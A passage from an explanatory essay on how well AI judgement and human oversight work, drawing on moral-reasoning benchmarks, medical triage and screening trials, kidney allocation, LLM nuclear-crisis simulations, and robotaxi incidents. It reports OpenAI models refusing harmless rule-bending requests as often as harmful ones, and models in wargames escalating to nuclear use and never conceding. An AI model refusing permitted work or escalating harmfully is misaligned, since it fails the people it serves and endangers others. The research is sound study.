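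But the smallest model in the table captured 81%, and two others with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge for this task. The task may instead be too easy to measure the skill that matters. In open answers, the lowest-scoring leading model is nearly 10 points ahead of the best small one, but the rubrics hardly separate the two groups.

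To help decide between these explanations, researchers could compare each model's rubric with the experts' rubric for a different dilemma as a control. If the model's rubric still captured half the points, much of the 81% would come from remarks that suit almost any case, such as considering everyone affected. The figure also depends on how strict the matching is. When Zhu and Lazar compared the wording of the rubrics numerically across all 500 public dilemmas, only 53.5% of the human points had a close match. They warn that this method misses similar ideas in different words, so the true overlap is probably higher, but the gap between the two figures is wide.

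Points made only by the models also outnumbered points made only by the experts by more than two to one. Many of the models' extra points were about how to reason, such as presenting both sides fairly or connecting the argument to the conclusion. A larger share of the experts' extra points concerned consequences in the particular case. In one dilemma, a music journalist has to decide whether to celebrate a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. GPT-5.4's rubric included the ongoing investigation and a suggestion to consult an editor. The expert noted that the other band members might be blameless and that another journalist might write the article anyway. The model's points are sensible, but the expert's require more thought about this particular band.

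Zhu and Lazar also criticized the experts' rubrics. MoReBench's experts were told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the criteria as too specific. One required an answer to describe how habitually ignoring a therapist's advice sets a bad precedent. The rewritten version requires only that the answer address the significance of the therapist's recommendation and the user's reasons for hesitating. After GPT-5.4 had rewritten such criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro had checked them, the average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

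Some of the original criteria were clearly unfair because they required answers to mention precedents, which a good answer needn't do. But the rewritten criteria were vaguer and therefore easier to meet, so higher scores were almost guaranteed. On the rewritten test, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 89.0%, compared with 89.9% for GPT-5.4 and 90.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Zhu and Lazar's reply refutes the claim that MoReBench shows models to be bad at moral reasoning. It doesn't establish that they are good at it, because a test can't show which models to trust when nearly all of them score about 90%. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write good rubrics and still fail in messier settings, and that their results don't settle whether it answers for the right reasons.

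### Answers that change with the wording

If a model responds to what matters in a case, its answer shouldn't depend on how someone asks the question. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models gave different, sometimes opposite, answers to identical questions depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words. Kilov and colleagues describe a similar 2022 study in which Albrecht and two colleagues reworded cases without changing their moral content and reversed the verdicts of models that had scored better than humans on an ethics test. Models also do much worse on the Defining Issues Test, a psychological test of moral reasoning, when researchers change the language or the prompt, according to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025).

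Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models show human biases in moral decisions more strongly than people do. One is *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from doing nothing. In driving, this bias could help when a car should stay where it is after a collision, but it would make things worse if the car were blocking an ambulance.

Models can also be biased towards one answer in yes-or-no questions. Suppose someone asks a model whether a car should pass the school vans at 17 mph, and then whether it should slow down first. A model that leans towards "no" may reject both, even though the car has to do one or the other. Developers could catch this by asking every question both ways.

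Unrelated emotional text can also change a model's verdict. Zhu and Lazar report that Shaw and colleagues (2026) found it could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. This is compatible with the stable lists that Kilov and colleagues found using emotional stories from Shaw's study, because Kilov's team checked which features a model listed, while Shaw's team checked what it decided. A model could list the children, the hidden pavement and the passenger's delay each time, and still give the delay more weight after reading a sad story. The two studies also tested different sets of models, so some of the difference may be because models have improved.

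People are also inconsistent, and they showed omission bias before language models did. But different drivers have different biases, while a company that installed one model in every car would give all of them the same bias.

Lazar and two colleagues tested whether a model's preferences are consistent across many questions. They wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each clearly better than the one before, and had models choose between these and unrelated alternatives. In an invented example, a set runs from saving one person to saving seven, and the alternative is funding a library. A model that chose to save three people over the library 60% of the time should choose to save four at least that often. The best models scored 70% to 80% for keeping to this pattern, while a model without the usual training on ratings and sample answers scored 10%.

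Chance probably explains some of the remaining violations. The team repeated each comparison 20 times, and when two options are evenly matched, a percentage based on 20 choices is typically off by about 11 percentage points. Lazar suspects there is also a more fundamental cause, because the models were less consistent on subjects further from their training. If this pattern is real, a model would be least dependable in the unusual situations where people most want its judgement.

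### What a written test leaves out

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), reviewed 69 evaluations of language models' moral abilities published from 2020 to 2025. Only one required the model to pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information. Only five used anything other than text, and three tested whether the model could tell that it needed more facts before deciding. That last skill matters for self-driving cars, because a car that can't see past a van or judge the depth of floodwater should wait or slow down until it has more information.

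Nearly all of these studies measure what a model writes about a case, but a model that identifies the right action may not take it. Lazar calls the first ability analytical competence and the second practical competence. One of his team's experiments comes closer to measuring practical competence. It records whether models will help a user get round a rule that is unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, when doing so would harm nobody. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not refusing was justified. Grok, from xAI, helped with the harmless requests and with many of the harmful ones. Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones, though they still refused too often.

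A driving system needs the same skill when a van blocks its lane and road rules forbid crossing the solid line. A model that always obeyed the rules would wait behind the van indefinitely, and one that treated them as optional would cross without enough care. Both might still explain the line's purpose well in an essay about the case.

Tests that use video are closer to real situations, because nobody has picked out the important facts beforehand. In 2025, Rezaei and colleagues tested models on social norms in scenes filmed from a first-person view and found that they did far worse than people. Lazar thinks that many of the multiple-choice questions had no single right answer, which would make the models look worse than they are. His group has labelled 190 video clips for a test that asks for an open-ended analysis instead, but has no human results for comparison.

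Even with video, the model can reason without a time limit. Kilov and colleagues set their eight models to a high level of reasoning and gave them no deadline. A car at 17 mph, the speed of the Waymo in Santa Monica, travels about 76 metres in ten seconds. A model that took ten seconds to work out that children might run from behind a queue of cars would finish after the car had passed them.

Developers could instead describe hundreds of school streets to a model months in advance, have people check the speeds it recommends and its reasons, and build the approved speeds into the planner. The written experiments are much more relevant to this use, because people choose what to tell the model and have time to reject a bad answer. The car would still have to recognise such a street when it came to one.

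## Tests in medicine and in simulated military crises

Researchers have tested AI in a large randomised trial in medicine, but not in driving. Waymo has to compare its cars with other drivers in the same places, whereas a screening programme can randomly choose which women's scans radiologists read with the help of software, so that any other difference between the two groups is due to chance.

### Breast screening in Sweden

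The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested AI-supported screening with 105,934 women in Sweden's public screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Lund University explains that the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

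*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found one more cancer and two more recalls per 1,000 women with the software. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that the full results were better, with 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading for radiologists. That reduction implies about 1.1 readings per scan instead of two. The table adds later results from HealthDay (2026) and epocrates.

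| Result | With software | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) counted these cancers to learn what the readers had missed. The count provides much of the feedback that screening normally lacks.

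With about 53,000 women in each group, there were roughly 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without, a difference of 11. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 13 between groups of this size, so the result doesn't support ecancer's report that the software "reduces" such diagnoses by 12%. The trial did show that the software was no worse than standard reading, which is what the researchers had set out to test.

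Radiologists using the software found about 74 more cancers, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found within two years without the software. Radiologists would presumably have found some of them at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But if some were harmless, the 80.5% figure makes the software look better than it is, because finding a harmless cancer counts as a success.

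Reading mammograms suits software for the same reasons that braking for pedestrians does. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. A biopsy or the passage of time usually shows who was right. In the MASAI trial, however, a radiologist read every scan and radiologists decided whom to recall. The trial therefore did not test software working alone, and was more like a test of driver-assistance software than of a driverless car.

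In a retrospective comparison of two versions of the software, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening. The radiologists' reading mattered because a programme in which people read only the top-scoring scans could have missed the other 13%.

People also chose the cut-offs. At the interim rates, for every 1,000 women screened, about 15 had a false alarm and six had a cancer found. Better software can improve that ratio, but it can't determine how many frightened women and unnecessary biopsies are worth one earlier diagnosis.

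### Emergency advice from chatbots

Deciding how urgently a sick person needs care is harder because the symptoms may fit several conditions and waiting for more information can be dangerous. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that gives health advice to the public. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent evaluation of the chatbot's safety.

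Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to obtain 960 responses from ChatGPT Health. It had to choose whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within a few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department immediately. Its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, and it sent about 65% of people with non-urgent problems to a doctor, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). In one case it described the signs of early respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting. Some experimental driving models show a similar mismatch between their written reasoning and the path they choose.

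Ramaswamy said that the chatbot did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes but struggled when the danger was less obvious (Digital Health, *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*). Remarks that played down the symptoms made a shift towards less urgent advice much more likely, with an odds ratio of 11.7 (epocrates, *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, 2026). As a hypothetical example, if the chance of such advice was 10% without the remark, it would be about 57% with it. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect.

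The 52% figure is less reliable than it seems because, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, it rests on just four cases, each in 16 versions. Two cases concern a severe asthma attack and two concern diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health got 33 of the 64 versions wrong, and 28 of those errors were about asthma. It got one of the four basic versions wrong.

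Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic versions to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the wording and the form of the answer.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies given advice that was not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | One of four letters only | 21% |

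In every free-text answer that counted as an error, the model told the patient to get medical help the same day. The two language models that graded the answers had to fit this advice into one of the four categories, and they chose "within 24 to 48 hours". Many answers also set conditions, such as going to the emergency department if a blood-sugar reading was high. A doctor who reviewed a sample of 23 answers from the wider set of cases rated 20 safe.

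In another experiment by the same team, the format had the opposite effect. Given a differently written asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely.

The team could not test ChatGPT Health directly, so these results don't show that it is safe. The team also can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the graders scored it. But a rate that varies from 17% to 50% depending on the format is a poor estimate of how often a chatbot would fail real patients, who can answer its questions.

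Having a person check only the cases in which a model is unsure may catch few of its errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of the answers with a rating, including all 23 in which they underestimated a psychiatric emergency. Similarly, a driverless car won't request help from remote staff when it passes a school too fast.

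Failing to recognise ketoacidosis is a clinical error, comparable to a car's failure to recognise a road-closure sign. How much risk to accept before sending someone to hospital is a question of values. If $L$ is the harm of missing an emergency and $c$ is the cost of an unnecessary trip, the patient should go when the probability of an emergency exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{c}{c + L}$$

Someone who thinks a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a wasted trip should send patients to emergency care when their risk is above about 2%, but the threshold rises to about 9% for someone who thinks it is only ten times as bad. The two would disagree about a patient with a 5% risk even if they agreed on every medical fact.

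The asthma cases may involve a disagreement of this kind. The test's answer key required an immediate trip to the emergency department, but the reviewing doctor thought other advice was also defensible for a patient who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. The doctor and whoever wrote the key may have estimated the danger differently or been willing to accept different levels of it. In either case, the test would count a model's departure from the key as a clinical error.

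### Choosing who gets a kidney

A hospital can give a kidney to only one patient, so a conflict of values remains no matter how good the medical information is. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave language models 14 choices between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. Each model answered the full set 60 times. The researchers compared the results with people's answers to the same questions in an earlier study.

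Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependants, while most people favoured those with more. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models also favoured patients with more dependants when nothing else differed, but their choices no longer matched people's when age and drinking differed too. A model can therefore match people's choices on each factor separately and still weigh the factors against each other differently.

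The models' answers also varied much less than people's. People chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. Comparing one model with many people can exaggerate the difference, as with the Moral Machine. But the models also rarely chose to toss a coin when the researchers offered that option, whereas people expressed indecision more often. If every hospital used the same model, close cases would be settled the same way each time, which would hide reasonable people's disagreement about them. Further training on a small set of human decisions brought the models' answers closer to people's, but did not fully reproduce people's pattern of indecision.

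The American organ allocation system ranks patients by published criteria such as waiting time, tissue match and distance from the donor. It gives no points for having children or drinking little, so a model that copied the public's answers perfectly would break its rules. Agreement with the public would therefore be the wrong standard for evaluating real allocation policy, which Dickerson and colleagues did not set out to do.

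In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) used records from the American transplant waiting list. They first asked three models whether particular kidneys suited particular patients. A match required compatible blood types, a height difference of less than 12.5 cm and a weight difference of less than 15 kg. Giving the models these criteria raised their accuracy from 69–78% to 80–88%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still rejected half of the suitable pairs.

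A few lines of ordinary code would have got every pair right, because the test needs only two subtractions and a table of blood types. Developers have since replaced all three models, and newer ones would probably do better. Still, a hospital has no reason to use a language model for a decision it can write down as a simple rule.

Murray and colleagues then had the models rank 15 suitable patients for each of 20 kidneys. For one kidney, all three models ranked the only two patients with blood type AB at the bottom. This is a sensible consideration, since those patients can accept a kidney from a donor of any blood type and so have more chances of a match. The models' preferences by sex are harder to defend. When the researchers left out blood type, height and weight, GPT-4o and Claude chose women more often than their share of the candidates would predict, and Gemini 2.0 Pro chose men more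 often.

Such a mismatch does not prove discrimination. If the men on a list had waited longer, a rule based only on waiting time would choose more men without considering sex. A patient who isn't chosen under a published rule can check why. If a language model does the ranking, it can write a plausible reason, but the patient can't tell whether that reason determined the result.

Public rules for allocating kidneys show that a society can settle a conflict of values well enough for software to act on it. People debate the criteria and their weights in advance, and a program uses them to allocate each kidney. Waymo could open its planner's weights to the same kind of debate.

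### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can't run randomised trials of nuclear crises, so they use games and written scenarios. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models control invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and that a few arms races ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

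In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer and more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The study included 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Both sides chose at the same time. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one.

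Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. That figure includes every action at or above a tactical strike on his scale, two of which are threats to attack cities, so the share of games in which a side used a nuclear weapon may be lower. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose slightly less extreme actions, and accidents then led to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

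GPT-5.2 reached the level of a tactical strike in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game but won 75% of those with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't attribute the whole difference to time pressure. But testing GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have made it seem much more restrained than it was.

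Payne acknowledges that the scenarios are artificial and writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A real leader has advisers, allies and officers who might refuse an order, and knows that people will die. The game also rewarded aggression. On each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession while its opponent attacked would therefore have lost ground. The models did not see this formula, but they saw the results of earlier turns.

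Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. Gemini chose all-out war in a scenario where, according to its instructions, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation" and success required "decisive nuclear action". Its choice is better evidence that it followed those instructions than that it would start a war without them.

The choice of model matters as well as the rules. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in an open-ended scenario, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Other models escalated much further in the same scenario. It is less clear whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been, because Payne compares them with real leaders since 1945. A comparison with people playing the same game would be fairer.

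Jensen and colleagues ran a test with no scoring and no opponent. They wrote 76 short crisis scenarios and asked eight models to recommend one of five responses to each. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in between 8% and 22%.

Payne's 95% is higher partly because it is a share of games rather than of individual choices. An average game in his study had about 16 turns with two choices each, or roughly 31 choices. If each choice had a 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, the highest rate Jensen and colleagues found for any model, about 45% of games would include nuclear use. The remaining difference could come from the scoring, the briefings, the opponent's moves or the models used.

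The models' advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in strategy. Without answers from human experts for comparison, nobody can say whether either rate is too high.

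Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues are more concerned that models will shape the assessments and options that reach those people. A staff officer who asked a model for advice only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite recommendation.

### Where caution has no clear meaning

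Driverless cars can usually slow down or stop as a tolerable fallback. A medical chatbot can send doubtful cases to hospital, but this leads to unnecessary trips and crowded emergency departments.

Kidney allocation has no such fallback, because an unused kidney soon becomes useless and any choice leaves somebody waiting. It therefore resembles a collision dilemma, except that it arises every day and people have time to agree on rules beforehand.

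Strategists have argued for decades about whether backing down in a nuclear crisis is more likely to prevent a war or encourage the next attack. Doctors could count interval cancers two years after a scan, but no crisis between great powers has ended in nuclear use, so a model's advice can't be checked against outcomes. More simulations could show how consistent that advice is and how it changes under pressure, but not whether following it would prevent a war.

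## Studies of human oversight

Many people would address doubts about AI judgement by having software handle routine decisions and a person make the judgement calls. This is a form of *human oversight*, in which a person can understand, correct or stop a system's decision in time. Driverless-car companies and hospitals already rely on versions of it. How well it works depends largely on what people can do in the time they have.

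### How quickly people can respond

Slowing a car from 17 to 6 mph, as in the Santa Monica collision, takes about 0.6 seconds at a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared. Waymo says a signal between a car and its remote staff typically takes 150 milliseconds each way for American centres and 250 for those abroad. Exchanging a question and answer with an American centre would therefore take about half of that braking time, even if the person answered instantly.

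Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Senator Markey that a lorry must stay safe even if no remote assistant responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Waymo told him that advice arrives on average "a matter of seconds" after a request, but gave no exact figure. A car at 17 mph travels 38 metres in five seconds. Waymo says it doesn't use these requests to avoid collisions, and that its software resolves the vast majority of them before anyone answers.

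Drivers also need time to take back control from an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels nearly 80 metres. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people took over without urgency on a simulated motorway. The median was about 4.6 seconds, or 6 seconds when drivers had been reading, and the slowest took almost 26 seconds. These figures may understate the time drivers need, because a driver can grip the wheel before understanding what is happening.

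The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey is concerned about signal delays, which average about 100 to 300 milliseconds one way at the companies that disclosed them. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. But that research is about steering from a distance. A quarter-second delay hardly matters when a car has already stopped, and nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

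Remote staff can be useful once a car has stopped. After the Santa Monica collision, a Waymo agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Deciding whether to move a car after it hits someone takes judgement, and the decision can often wait a minute. If a person had checked the camera images before the Cruise car pulled over in 2023, they might have realised that the woman was unaccounted for and kept the car still. But Waymo told the senator that its cars will pull over after a collision with or without confirmation from staff, so a person may not get the chance to check the images first.

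### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving east in clear weather on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. A school bus had stopped on the other side to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary account.

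A Waymo sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed it and the bus. An agent in Novi then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past with the stop arms still extended, followed by the car behind it. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, without a crash.

Whether a bus has its signals on is a routine question that can be checked. The software correctly stopped, but a person's mistake then led it to make the wrong decision, whereas people usually expect human oversight to correct the software's mistakes.

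Senator Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American driving licence or was looking at an outdated image. A foreign licence seems an unlikely explanation because the agent worked in Michigan, and Waymo accepts foreign licences only for staff in the Philippines. An outdated image also seems unlikely because the bus was already signalling when the car stopped. The NTSB has not reported what the agent could see or how long the agent took to answer.

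Every company told Markey's office that its software would ignore dangerous advice. The software can check a suggested path against the car's sensor data, and Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. An answer to a factual question is harder to check, because the car requests one when its sensor data is inconclusive.

The car could still have given the answer less weight. As an invented example, suppose the software is 90% sure that a bus is loading children, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is

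$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

The chance is about one in three, and waiting takes perhaps half a minute, so the car should stay where it is. An independent "No" from a second agent would cut the chance to about 2%, which is still high when children may be crossing. A single answer could bring it below one in a thousand only if agents were wrong less than once in about 9,000 answers.

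### Confirmation requests in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In some cases, a car first sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for an answer.

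Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that some traffic signals had failed by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. In over 96% of these cases the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives a similar number. Both seem to have counted stops as cars.

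According to Waymo's account, confirmation requests were an important cause of the evening's stoppages. Some of the 1,593 stops were due to congestion or other drivers' behaviour, but Waymo has not published a breakdown, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the requests contributed.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo blocked its way. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

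The evening backlog doesn't explain all the problems. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before requests surged, had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic. An earlier warning came in June 2025, when city dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response.

A moderate increase in requests can cause a long delay. Suppose 20 agents answer requests from cars and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 40 requests a minute. Cars rarely wait long when 30 requests arrive each minute, but at 50 the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one will take seven and a half minutes to reach an agent.

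Driverless cars are especially prone to surges in requests for human help because they share software and tend to become unsure at the same time. The resulting jam is also difficult to clear. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to move them in a particular order, which is hard if they treat each car as a separate case.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He seems right that the cars could handle dark junctions. But Waymo had also chosen to make them wait for permission, which it described as a precaution from its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller.

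Waymo responded by reducing the human role. It can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, and its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that cars at dark lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026)). This is probably sensible, because the rule for a dark signal is clear and the cars had followed it thousands of times. Any loss of safety depends on how often remote agents had told a car not to go, which Waymo has not published.

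### Whether people and AI do better together

The Austin agent made a decision worse, but one case can't show how often this happens. The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system and the two together did the same task. The researchers compared the combination with whichever did better alone, using a standardised difference:

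$$g = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{together}} - \bar{x}_{\text{best alone}}}{s}$$

On average, combinations of people and AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better one's results. Combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone.

Combining people with software improved on the people's results by 0.46 when the people were better alone, but worsened the software's results by 0.54 when the software was better. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the software was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In one on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the software 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at recognising which of the software's suggestions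 to ignore.

A short calculation shows why accurate software is hard to improve on. Suppose the software is right in a share $a$ of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its wrong decisions but spoils a share $f$ of its right ones. The reviewer increases the number of right decisions only if

$$c(1-a) > fa$$

If the software is right 99% of the time and the reviewer catches half of its errors, the reviewer must wrongly override fewer than about one in 200 correct decisions to reduce the total number of mistakes. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. However, a reviewer who stops a car needlessly ten times but once prevents it from driving past children boarding a bus may well be worth having.

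The study is weaker evidence against dividing work between people and software. The researchers assigned them separate parts of a task in advance in only three of the experiments, and in most of the others both worked on the same decision. The experiments also needed a way to score the results, so they provide little evidence about who should settle a conflict of values.

### Over-reliance among clinicians

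*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how far radiologists accept software's suggestions without catching its errors. In the study, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 scans in the main set.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
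|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, experienced radiologists did much better than less experienced ones, but even the most experienced misclassified more than half of the scans.

In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists who used AI found more cancers with no increase in false alarms. This is compatible with the over-reliance seen in Dratsch's study, because over-reliance does less harm when the software is rarely wrong. If the suggestions in that study had been right 95% of the time instead of 70%, the least experienced group would have classified about 77% of scans correctly instead of 62%, even if they were just as easily misled.

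Showing people the software's reasons may not stop them from following its mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Images highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction did not significantly reduce this drop, even though some highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

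Using AI may also weaken the skills people need to check it or to take over when it fails. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

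### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was sitting at the wheel to take over if the software failed.

NTSB investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. But the software kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before taking emergency action, to avoid reacting to false alarms, so the car sounded its warning 0.2 seconds before the impact.

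The operator had been watching her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

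In 1948 Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for an occasional double jump, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. A safety driver has to watch for many hours, with long stretches when nothing goes wrong, so telling drivers to pay attention is unlikely to be enough.

Waymo's remote staff respond only when a car sends a request for help, so they don't have to keep watch in this way. But this also means nobody is watching when a car passes the school vans too fast.

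### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

In a clear case from aviation, a person contradicted a correct automated instruction. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, Germany. The controller responsible for both aircraft, in Zurich, was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and a visual collision warning on his radar.

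About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the two planes' collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate with each other, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL pilots followed their system, but the Russian pilots followed the controller, so both planes descended. All 71 people on board died.

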